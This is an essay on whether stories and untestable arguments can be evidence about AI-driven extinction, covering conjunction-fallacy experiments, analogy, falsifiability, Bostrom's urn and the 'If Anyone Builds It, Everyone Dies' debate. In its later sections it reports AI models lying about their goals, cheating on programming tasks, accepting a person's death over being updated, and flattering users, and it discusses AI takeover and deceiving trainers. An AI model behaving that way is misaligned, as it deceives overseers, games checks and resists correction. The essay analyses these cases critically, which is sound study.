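The author agreed that this exact scenario is unlikely but thought this class of failure was quite plausible. The scenario assumes that AIs aren't vastly more capable than people, that their goals aren't very coherent and don't extend beyond the Earth, and that no single system is in charge. It also assumes that the AIs pursue their targets far enough to kill everyone, but not so far that the factories stop making things we would recognise. The author said it wasn't at all clear whether these assumptions were true.

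A reader can consistently reject the exact scenario and still take seriously the class of scenarios it belongs to. The exact scenario requires all of these assumptions to be true, but the class includes many other scenarios, so the class can be much more probable.

But someone who defends the class has to say what belongs to it. The sceptical reader thought the worst likely result of automated companies was permanent inequality, with the companies' shareholders owning almost everything. People in that world would also have lost much of their control over the economy, but they would still be alive. If the class includes such worlds, evidence for it isn't necessarily evidence that civilisations die.

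### Somebody chose the ending

Because Alice and Charlie discover the toys, readers can easily feel that they have discovered something too. But suppose we want to know whether automated economies usually kill the people who build them or hardly ever do. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{P(\text{everyone in the story dies}\mid\text{they usually kill})}{P(\text{everyone in the story dies}\mid\text{they hardly ever do})}\approx 1$$

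The author could have written the same ending in either case. They chose it because they found Bostrom's phrase "incredibly poetic" and wanted to write the tragedy it suggested, which meant that nobody could be left alive. They also said that they picked the economic loops for simplicity, diversity and storytelling value, and hadn't tried to work out which were most likely.

A story can be indirect evidence if it reflects what a well-informed person believes. An epidemiologist's novel about a plague, for example, might draw on years of experience with real diseases. But the epidemiologist may have made the plague deadlier to improve the plot, so it would be better to ask them directly.

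In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, named this mistake "generalising from fictional evidence". When he brought up advanced AI, people often mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in reply. He thought they treated the films like historical cases rather than prophecies, as if a nuclear war had really happened on another planet and the only question was whether it would happen here.

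Yudkowsky had caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had cited the most advanced character in one of Vernor Vinge's novels, who wasn't very powerful, as evidence that Vinge didn't expect brain implants to make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky indignantly answered that this character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a person who had never existed.

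Yudkowsky gave several reasons why fiction makes a poor forecast. Writers need an interesting plot, and he quoted Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Correcting for this wouldn't be enough, because a story has to follow a single course of events and settle details such as what the hero is carrying, while a forecaster can give a 30 per cent chance to one outcome and 20 per cent to another, or say "I don't know".

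He also objected to starting a discussion with a film's scenario, even if everyone knows it is fiction. One *bit* of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis. If a detailed scenario is one of $2^{100}$ equally likely possibilities, then 98 bits of evidence bring its odds to about

$$2^{-100}\times 2^{98}=\tfrac14$$

which is a probability of 20 per cent. Six more bits would raise this to 94 per cent. Nearly all the evidence goes into finding the scenario among the alternatives, and people who begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have skipped that work.

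This is a good argument against starting from a film's plot. It is weaker against using a story to introduce a broad class of outcomes, because a broad class needs far fewer bits. But psychologists have shown that a vivid story makes it hard to keep thinking about the class.

### Why details persuade

A detailed outcome can't be more probable than the same outcome without the details. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

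$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(B)$$

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They then chose which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 per cent chose the second answer.

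Experiments on forecasting are closer to our subject. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chance of a disaster in the following year. For half of them, it was a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. For the other half, it was an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood, even though the first question covered every such flood on the continent, whatever its cause.

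Most of the 115 people in the next experiment were professional analysts attending a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated a 0.14 per cent probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the probability of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and its estimate was more than three times as high, at 0.47 per cent.

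Causes and motives are especially persuasive. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. This rose to 50 per cent when the option also said he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police. The headlines in "A Disneyland Without Children" similarly give a reason for each step towards extinction, so each one makes the ending feel more probable, even though it adds another thing that has to happen.

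If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten is only about 35 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman add that people tend to judge an outcome more probable when it follows from a chain of likely steps than when it could come about in many unlikely ways, even if the two are equally probable. Our survival might be an outcome of the second kind. A court ruling, a strike, a financial crash or a change in what AIs are trained to do could each break the chain in the story, even though each may be unlikely and would make a weak ending.

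The forecasters have a partial defence. Each saw only one version of the question, so nobody gave two estimates that contradicted each other. Someone who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland could reasonably raise their estimate of a diplomatic crisis after reading about one. But either the forecasters who weren't told about the invasion missed an important way for relations to break down, or those who were told gave it too much weight.

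The best case for learning from stories is that they can bring to mind possibilities we had missed. Suppose I think a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening in the ways I know about, and a story makes me think of another way, which I would put at 1 per cent. I should raise my total to about 3 per cent. I could have worked out this possibility for myself, and the story isn't evidence that it happens. Tversky and Kahneman similarly say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help to set limits on its probability, but are highly misleading as the main way of estimating it.

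Merely imagining an outcome can make people expect it more. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major bowl game, but their predictions of its season record were no different. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that we judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily.

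In 1982 Gregory and colleagues found that imagining something could affect behaviour. They asked some homeowners to imagine themselves enjoying cable television and gave others ordinary information about it. Those who had imagined having it were later more likely to subscribe. But imagining it may have made them want it more, as well as expect it more.

These effects don't always appear. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a version of the Linda experiment with 1,032 people. Each estimated how many out of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average answer was about 10 for bank tellers and 19 for people who were both bank tellers and feminists, so the effect was still there. But it did not appear for James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family. People guessed that of 100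 people like James, about 18 were Republicans and 15 were both Republicans and artists. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction that logic requires.

Changing how a question is asked can also reduce mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question than for the first. When the question was about numbers of men out of 100, only 25 per cent made this mistake. The share fell to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

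We can ask the same kind of question after reading a story. Out of 100 planets that automate their economies, how many end up with nobody left? On how many of those do the factories keep making goods? On how many of those do they make toys? Nobody knows the numbers, but asking in this order makes it obvious that none can be larger than the one before it.

### Analogies with a planet that isn't there

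Someone who accepts all this might still call the story an analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse gave the standard account of how analogies work in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). An analogy has a *source*, which we know about, and a *target*, which we want to know about. In the analogy between sound and light, for example, echoes correspond to reflections, loudness to brightness and pitch to colour. Hesse distinguished these similarities between the two cases from the causal relations within each. She thought an analogy supports a conclusion only if, in the source, the matched features are causally connected to the feature we want to infer.

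In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha set a stricter standard for arguments from analogy. Anyone making such an argument must state how the known similarities are connected, in the source, to the further feature being inferred. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would prevent it.

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was reasonable to suppose other planets had living creatures, because they were so much like the Earth. They go round the Sun, get their light from it and obey the same law of gravity, and some have moons. These similarities are real, but gravity acts on dead rocks too, and nobody had shown that having a moon had anything to do with the Earth's having life. Sunlight is a better reason because plants depend on it, and by Bartha's standard that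 one similarity supports Reid's conclusion more than a long list of similarities with no known connection to life.

Hume's Philo said that an analogy gets weaker as the two cases become less alike. The planet in "A Disneyland Without Children" is very much like the Earth, but we can't treat the likeness as a discovery, because the author copied the Earth, down to the speeches. The author also invented what happened next. Researchers could check the story of Easter Island against its gardens and bones, but there is no physical evidence against which to check the story of Alice and Charlie's planet.

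So the connections need support from outside the story. This table goes through the main ones.

| In the story | Support from outside it | What would have to be true here |
|---|---|---|
| Automated companies displace the others | Good: companies often lose business to rivals with cheaper methods | AIs can run whole companies better than people |
| Companies meet their targets but serve people worse | Good: schools that teach to the test are a familiar example | Nobody corrects the targets in time |
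| Governments fail to stop them | Some: industries often delay or weaken regulation | Governments still fail when people are starving |
| AIs trade in loops without people | Little: companies trade with each other now, but their owners and final customers are people | AIs control money and spend it on goals of their own |
| The last people are rich and can't get food | Little: famines mostly kill the poor | Nobody will sell food to people who can pay |

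The evidence is weaker for the end of the story, when people die. We have good reason to believe that competition spreads profitable methods and that targets can go wrong, because we have seen both happen many times. None of those cases led to anything like extinction.

The last row may be unfair to the author, since "rich on paper" could mean that money no longer buys much. If automated companies can outbid everyone for land, people with large bank balances may still be unable to afford food. Similarly, during the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants exported food while people who couldn't afford it starved. This reading makes the ending easier to believe, but the ending then relies even more on the AIs having money and reasons to spend it.

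### Fables and models

Scientists also invent settings. Physicists describe planes without friction, and economists describe towns with two goods and no government. These settings are useful, so people can learn from imaginary cases.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright compares scientific models with fables in *The Dappled World* (1999). She takes an example from the German writer Gotthold Lessing, in which a marten eats a grouse, a fox kills the marten and a wolf kills the fox. The moral is that the weaker are always prey to the stronger. The animals are made up, but the moral is an abstract claim that may be true of real cases, even ones without animals. In the same way, a model can contain objects that don't exist and still show how something like a force works.

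She later suggested that many models are more like parables. A fable often includes its moral, but people who hear a parable have to use other knowledge to work out the lesson. In the parable of the labourers in the vineyard, those who worked for an hour get the same pay as those who worked all day. A listener who knew nothing about Christianity might think the lesson was about how to set wages.

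Cartwright uses Galileo's experiments to explain when an artificial setting can teach us something. Galileo rolled balls down smooth slopes, which removed most of the friction and showed what gravity does by itself. The result is useful elsewhere because gravity does the same thing on a rough slope, where friction also acts. But economists often need extra assumptions to get any result from a model, and these may be responsible for the result. In one of her examples, a model by Christopher Pissarides, unemployed people lose their skills, employers respond by creating fewer jobs, and unemployment lasts longer. This is plausible, but we need to know whether it would still happen without the model's simplifications, such as workers who live for exactly two periods.

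"A Disneyland Without Children" has parts of both kinds. Competition between companies that pursue a number may be like gravity on the smooth slope, because it would push in the same direction in a more complicated world. The other kind includes the assumptions that technology has stopped advancing, that the AIs have no interest in space, and that their leftover goals happen to fit together into an economy that runs for ever. Without these, people might still lose control of the economy, but their fate could be quite different.

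I think the story teaches something in Cartwright's sense. Its moral is that an economy can do extremely well by its own measures while the people it was meant to serve do badly. Milder cases of this already exist, and readers who hadn't thought about it may now notice them. "Automated civilisations die out" is a much stronger moral, and it depends on the assumptions the author was least sure of.

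### Klurl and Trapaucius

Eighteen years after warning people about fictional evidence, Yudkowsky faced the same accusation. In 2025 he published a dialogue of about 23,000 words between two intelligent machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, and asked readers to treat it as non-fiction in a fictional frame. (Readers have made a similar complaint about the parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares.)

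Trapaucius has put simple self-copying chemicals on a planet to see what evolves. On his last visit, 20,000 years ago, creatures made of flesh were making stone axes and bows. He finds them comical, and is sure that they can't have become dangerous and will naturally do what machines like him want. Klurl isn't sure of either, so they hurry back, arguing on the way. By then the creatures are modern humans, with nuclear weapons and the internet. In the allegory, humans stand for artificial intelligence, and Trapaucius stands for people who expect it to be obedient.

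One critic complained that Klurl's guesses are suspiciously good. The possibilities Klurl raises keep matching what the machines later find, which Yudkowsky knows but Klurl can't. The critic wrote a parody in which two characters argue about the next number a machine will produce. One gives silly reasons why it won't be 8,888,888,888, the other dismisses them, and the machine then produces that number. The second character looks wise without having given any reason to expect it. In the critic's view, Yudkowsky had smuggled in evidence in the same way.

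A defender replied that the examples weren't fictional, because human beings exist. If Klurl had raised possibilities that never came true anywhere, readers could have doubted that they were possible. Klurl also says only that Trapaucius has no right to rule possibilities out, and doesn't claim to know what the creatures will be like.

They then argued about when a story is fair. The critic gave the example of an unfair story that promotes prayer by having someone pray and then win the lottery. Both things happen, but hardly anyone who prays wins the lottery. The defender agreed, and compared it with a story about someone who fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds. We accept that story because it shows what usually happens. So whether a story is fair depends on what the world is like, and people who disagree about the world will disagree about whether the story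 is fair.

The defender seems right about what Trapaucius said. Trapaucius claimed that creatures like these couldn't become dangerous and would be obedient by nature. A single real exception refutes a claim of that kind, and humans would be one even if Yudkowsky had never written the dialogue.

The critic is right about Klurl's record. A forecaster who gets several unlikely things right normally deserves more trust, but Yudkowsky already knew the answers when he wrote Klurl's forecasts. We also can't learn from one planet how often such creatures become dangerous. Another reader pointed out that if Trapaucius had started life on many planets like the Earth, very few might have produced a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky wrote about one that did, and the dialogue could only have had readers on such a planet.

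The defender admitted that some readers might conclude that such things are easier to predict than they are, but didn't see a simple way to avoid this without losing the familiar examples. Another reader suggested giving Klurl some wrong guesses, which seems a good idea. If he had raised ten possibilities and three had come true, he would still have refuted Trapaucius without seeming able to foresee the future.

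### Writing the rival fable

The first step in learning from a story like "A Disneyland Without Children" is to state its mechanism without the planet, the explorers or the toys. For example, companies that let AIs pursue profit outgrow those that don't, the AIs find ways to profit that don't depend on people, and people can no longer stop them or compete with them for land and food. If we can't state a story's mechanism this way, there is nothing in it to test.

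The next step is to list the premises and ask where each one came from. *Burdensome Details* asks a forecaster who predicts an arms race started by China how they know it will be China. Some premises, such as the spread of profitable methods, have evidence behind them. Others, such as AIs that want to keep offices stocked after everyone has died, are there because the plot needs them. Some, such as the colour of the toys, are decoration, and we can drop them without changing anything.

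The next step is to look for differences between the story and the real world that would break the mechanism. For instance, shareholders can vote to replace a company's managers, and governments can seize its land. The author replies that by then people depend on automated managers and automated police, which is another premise to add to the list. Some differences could be good or bad for people. If AIs keep improving, which they don't in the story, they might understand better what people want from them, or they might get rid of people much sooner.

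Finally, we can rewrite the story with the opposite ending, changing as little as possible. Alice and Charlie reach the same grey planet and find the same toys, but this time the rover follows a vehicle from the factory to a town full of children. The video shows the same headlines about automated offices and record growth, then a law under which only people can own a company or keep its profits, and every citizen gets a share. An AI can still run a toy factory, but the factory closes if nobody wants toys.

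AI becomes equally good at business in both stories. The stories differ in whether AIs can control wealth that no person has a claim to, and whether people can enforce a law against it. Economists and lawyers can study both questions now, starting with who may legally own a company and how well governments have enforced ownership rules against powerful owners.

We can write a rival to any story, even a rival in which a dropped stone falls upwards, so the existence of a rival doesn't make the two endings equally likely. The rival's premises need as much outside support as the ones they replace. The original story has survived the test fairly well if the town full of children requires every government to pass the law in time and enforce it perfectly, but not if a few ordinary laws would be enough.

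## Should a claim that cannot be tested be dismissed?

We can usually test some of a story's premises but not its conclusion. The only direct way to find out whether an automated economy would kill everyone is to build one and observe the result. Critics often dismiss such claims as unfalsifiable. The word comes from Popper, who used it more narrowly than many people do now.

### What Popper's criterion measures

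According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper was struck as a young man by how open Einstein's theory was to refutation. It implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, which was very improbable on the physics of the time, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have shown that it was wrong. By contrast, Popper thought the psychoanalysts Freud and Adler could have explained any human behaviour he could think of. He thought Marxism had begun as a science because it made real predictions, but that its supporters had added new assumptions to save it when those predictions failed. He therefore proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that its supporters should agree beforehand which observations would count.

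Popper's falsifiability criterion separates science from everything else, but it doesn't measure how probable a theory is. He even thought scientists should prefer less probable theories, because a theory that rules out more is easier to test, though it is also more likely to be wrong. He also accepted that unscientific theories can be enlightening.

A claim that cannot be tested can still be almost certainly true. For example, there is almost certainly a mountain beyond the range of any telescope that is higher than any in the solar system, though nobody will ever check. Many claims that can be tested, such as that the Moon will vanish next Tuesday, are almost certainly false.

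The criterion is also hard to apply to claims about probability. If half of civilisations destroy themselves, a random sample of twenty could still contain none that did, although the chance of that is about one in a million. Popper knew about this problem and suggested that scientists agree to treat such improbable results as impossible. Under that convention, a sample of twenty civilisations whose histories had ended could refute the claim, but we have only one civilisation to observe, and its history has not ended.

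Claims that something exists cause a different difficulty. One example would prove the claim that some civilisation has lasted a billion years, but astronomers could search for ever without refuting it. The claim that every civilisation eventually destroys itself is even harder to test, because it could not be proved by any number of ruins or refuted by a survivor that might still destroy itself later. Adding a deadline makes the claim falsifiable. For example, humanity has survived for eighty years with nuclear weapons, which refutes the claim that every civilisation destroys itself within fifty years of acquiring them.

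### Testing the premises separately

In Bayesian reasoning, evidence for a premise can support a conclusion that nobody has observed. Suppose a conclusion requires two independent premises, each with a probability of 50 per cent, which gives the conclusion a probability of 25 per cent. An experiment then produces a result that is four times as probable if the first premise is true as if it is false. The probability of that premise rises to 80 per cent, and that of the conclusion to 40 per cent. Similarly, nobody has seen a nuclear winter, but climate scientists can measure how long soot from large forest fires stays in the upper air, and their findings should change our estimate of how likely a nuclear winter is.

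However good the evidence for the tested premise becomes, though, the probability of the conclusion can't rise above 50 per cent until somebody learns something about the untested one. Testing the easy premises thoroughly may therefore do little to support the conclusion.

The philosopher Richard Dawid argues in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that a theory can gain support before anyone tests it. String theory is an attempt to describe all the forces of nature together, and existing particle accelerators are far too weak to test it directly. Dawid thinks physicists may still have reasons to trust it, because they have searched hard for a rival and not found one, and because string theory has turned out to explain things it wasn't designed to explain. Earlier theories in particle physics had similar advantages and later passed their tests. For example, physicists predicted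 the Higgs particle in 1964, and many were confident it existed long before experimenters found it in 2012.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015) argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* that if good researchers can't find a rival to a theory, there may not be many to find. Suppose a problem is equally likely to have few possible solutions or many, and a particular theory has a 50 per cent chance of being right if there are few and a 10 per cent chance if there are many. Its overall probability is then 30 per cent. Suppose also that researchers looking for a rival have an 80 per cent chance of failing if there are few solutions and a 40 per cent chance if there are many. If they fail, the theory's probability rises to about 37 per cent. But if the problem is so difficult that they would fail however many solutions there were, the probability stays at 30 per cent.

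In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have often failed to think of alternative theories that fitted their evidence. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Darwin, for example, thought that particles from all over a parent's body collected in its reproductive organs and passed to its offspring. He seems never to have considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material. That idea also fitted his evidence, so his failure to think of it gave no reason to think it was wrong.

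This objection is much more damaging for theories about civilisations than for string theory. Particle physicists can point to earlier theories that passed their tests, whereas no theory about the long-run fate of civilisations has passed one. There are also many rival theories. In the 2015 edition of *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens … Where Is Everybody?*, the physicist Stephen Webb discusses 75 explanations of why we haven't met any aliens. There may well be other explanations, as well as dangers and defences, that nobody has thought of.

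### Seven steps

Many arguments about the future need several premises to be true together. If there are seven, and each has the same probability given that the earlier ones are true, then

$$0.9^7\approx 0.48 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7^7\approx 0.08$$

Suppose one person gives each step of a seven-step argument a 90 per cent chance of being true, and another gives each step 70 per cent. They may feel that they roughly agree, but the first thinks the conclusion is nearly six times as probable as the second does.

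This arithmetic is easy to misuse. You could divide getting to work tomorrow into seven steps, such as waking up, finding your keys and catching the train, and give each a cautious 90 per cent chance of success. Multiplying these would imply that you probably won't get there, although you do on almost every working day. The multiplication is correct, but the probability of each step should have been much closer to 1.

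The premises may also depend on one another. Suppose that in half of the possible worlds every step has a 95 per cent chance, perhaps because governments there are weak, and in the other half every step has a 45 per cent chance. Each step then has a 70 per cent chance on average, but the chance of all seven is about 35 per cent, not the 8 per cent found by multiplying the averages. This is a good reply to someone who estimated each step separately, but not to someone who estimated each step given all the earlier ones, because that person has already allowed for the dependence.

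Another reply is that several routes may lead to the same end. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, an essay about arguments for a sudden leap in machine intelligence, points out that any one of several reasons could be enough. If each route has seven steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening, three independent routes give a 23 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and ten give 58 per cent. But the routes are seldom independent. If they all require governments to fail to react, and the chance of that is 30 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 30 per cent, however many there are.

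We can also sometimes predict where a process will end without predicting the steps. Commenters argued about this under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. One gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. Another example was that a human can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but will certainly lose to it. Someone replied to the first commenter that chemists and physicists have strong evidence about where such processes end. We know the atom's half-life because physicists have watched many similar atoms decay, and we know Stockfish wins because it has won so often, but we have no such record for civilisations.

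It also matters which outcome we treat as needing an explanation. The same essay on disjunctions describes a man who planned to play a new lottery and thought his chance of winning was "fifty-fifty", since he would either win or not. Predicting that he will lose sounds bold only if we divide up the possibilities as he does. People who expect disaster from a new technology often think survival is the unlikely outcome, because many things would have to go right, while their critics think disaster is. Counting possible outcomes can't settle this, as we saw when we divided civilisations among two fates and then four.

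### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to taking balls from an urn. White balls are technologies that do good, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has taken out many balls without finding a black one, and it can't put any back, because people can't easily forget an invention.

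Nuclear weapons show why Bostrom takes black balls seriously. They need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only states have managed it. But physicists couldn't have known this before they worked out the details. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would then have destroyed cities, and police could hardly have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries.

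Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing serious harm, no authority can make states cooperate on global problems, and people have such varied motives that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

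We can test some of its premises much better than others.

| Premise | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|
| People will keep inventing powerful technologies | Yes, by watching what they invent |
| One of these would make mass destruction easy or tempting | Partly: one example would prove it, but no list of safe inventions could refute it |
| Some people would use it | Yes: the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which expected an apocalypse, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 |
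| Police and governments couldn't stop them | Partly: we can study how well they control existing weapons, but not unknown ones |
| Much stronger policing and global government would prevent the devastation | Not in practice, because no such world exists |

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, which is a claim that something exists. We can still investigate particular candidates. For example, biologists can estimate how much skill and equipment someone would need to make a dangerous virus, and the estimate would change how probable we think the premise is.

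The urn makes the hypothesis easy to remember, but it also implies things that aren't among these premises. People draw balls blindly, and each ball's colour is already fixed, whereas inventors choose what to work on, and how dangerous a technology is can depend on what else exists by then. An engineered virus might be a black ball in a world without vaccines and a grey one in a world that can make a vaccine in a week. Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, which would be impossible if inventions came at random.

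Suppose we accept the urn anyway. If a fraction $b$ of the balls are black, the chance of drawing $n$ harmless balls in a row is $(1-b)^n$. For a hundred draws, this is 0.003 per cent if one ball in ten is black, 37 per cent if one in a hundred is, and 90 per cent if one in a thousand is. So a hundred harmless inventions are strong evidence that black balls aren't common. But they favour an urn with no black balls over one where one in a thousand is black by only 1.1 to 1, the same weak ratio we got from a century of survival. Yet if one in a thousand is black, there is a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one in the next thousand draws.

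Observation selection matters less here than it does for extinction, because Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's people as devastation, which would leave billions of survivors to notice it. We can therefore take the absence of such devastation so far more or less at face value. But the low threshold means that the hypothesis could be true even if no civilisation ever ends. The Black Death probably killed a larger share of Europe's people, and European societies recovered.

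Popper would have objected to the word "unless" in the hypothesis because it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If the world strengthens its governments and no devastation follows, the hypothesis may still be true. It may also be true if governments stay as they are and nothing happens, since a devastating technology may come later. Only a disaster could confirm it directly. That is a good reason to test the premises one by one, and to be suspicious of anyone who is sure either way.

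### The argument over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence (an AI much more capable than people), it will kill everyone on Earth. Their conclusion is about our own future, but it is just as hard to test as a claim about civilisations in general. The argument relies on roughly four premises: training gives an AI goals that its makers didn't intend, a superintelligence could defeat humanity, it would have no reason to keep us alive, and its makers would get no second chance to correct it.

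Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that the book offers stories in place of evidence. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. They point out that the chapter on unintended goals contains about 800 words of dialogue between imaginary aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real AIs. They expect a theory about how training works to make predictions about the AIs we already have, though they don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

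They also make a historical complaint, similar to Popper's about Marxism. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict that companies would find it fairly easy to make capable language models behave in a friendly way, and have since insisted that their theory was always compatible with this.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence. *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website, lists six cases. An early version of the model Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write malicious software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, and one user found that it apologised when caught and then cheated again. In a scenario that the AI company Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models were willing to let a person die rather than undergo an update, or at least acted as if they were. The other cases are the model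 Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT flattering its users after an update, and chatbots feeding people's delusions.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all this behaviour is human, because Hitler was a person and people cheat, flatter and blackmail. They argue that if AIs have learned human vices from human writing, they aren't the alien minds the book describes. The blogger S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, cites ChatGPT's strange obsession with spirals as behaviour that isn't human. S.K. adds that human drives wouldn't be very reassuring either, since ordinary people supported the Nazis.

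That last reply may be right, but it changes the argument. The book predicts that a superintelligence would have goals almost unrelated to ours. One with human vices might also be extremely dangerous, but evidence of such vices in AIs supports a general warning about AI more than it supports this premise.

### Friendly behaviour as evidence

Most people who use chatbots find them friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares think this tells us little about whether the chatbots care about people, because companies train them until they behave that way. An AI that really cares about people would pass the training, but so might one with other drives that friendliness happens to satisfy. Friendly behaviour in ordinary use is therefore about equally likely from either kind of AI, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The book's website gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red, which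 might like red barns, bright colours, smooth movements of its arm or approving looks.

Barnett and colleagues object that we could say the same about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everybody, and the biscuits would look the same either way. We don't suspect poison, because we have no evidence of a plot.

We trust the colleague mainly because we know of many colleagues and hardly any were poisoners, which gives us a low prior based on a good reference class. Nobody has such a record for superintelligences, and the two sides classify AI differently. Barnett and colleagues treat it as another technology, or as something like a person who learns from a culture, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a new kind of mind. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post that partly agrees with Barnett and colleagues,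 also concludes that much of the disagreement is about priors, and that each side thinks the other has the burden of proof.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares can't cite the six cases as support for their theory and also hold that nothing about present AIs could count against it. If the cases support the theory, then it would have counted against the theory if AIs had never behaved like this.

### Dangers that need a capable AI

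Barnett and colleagues also argue that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everybody. A reader of the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems. An AI can't strategically deceive its trainers until it can work out how. S.K. adds that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people, so none would gain anything by trying.

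This reply is reasonable. A prisoner who has never tried to escape from a locked cell may not want to escape, or may know that an attempt would fail. The lack of plots by AIs so far is therefore weak evidence that future AIs will be safe.

But if the danger appears only above some level of ability, observations below that level can't do much to support the theory either. Its supporters then have to rely on theoretical arguments and analogy, and their confidence should reflect that. The same applies to people who expect the usual methods to keep a superintelligence safe, since they are also extending their experience with weak systems to strong ones. Until somebody builds a much more capable AI, the two theories may predict nearly the same things, which would leave little evidence to decide between them.

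### Evolution as an example of training

The main analogy in the book is with evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, and they did. Then people invented birth control. The book's website adds that men and women don't queue to donate to sperm and egg banks, though this could give them hundreds of offspring. Yudkowsky and Soares even ran an online poll. A strange being offers to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children next year, for a dollar. Since people have 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,700 children. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, only 51 per cent accepted. (Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously.)

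Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AIs, adjusts every connection in the network directly, which they think is more like how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had made the related objection that each generation of animals loses almost everything it learned when it dies. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests that breeding is a closer comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want.

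One reader of the repost doubted that AI companies have such fine control. The companies can change every connection, but that helps only if they know what each one should be. They make the changes using a fairly simple rule for scoring the AI's answers and another for updating the network, and both rules would easily fit into a genome.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and AI training differ, but think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that love and friendship evolved because our ancestors had to cooperate, compete and find mates in small groups, which AIs don't have to do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies that AIs begin by learning from a huge amount of human writing, so they probably acquire human-like concepts, such as honesty, very early. But an AI can understand honesty without caring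 about it, just as chatbots that feed people's delusions can explain why that is harmful.

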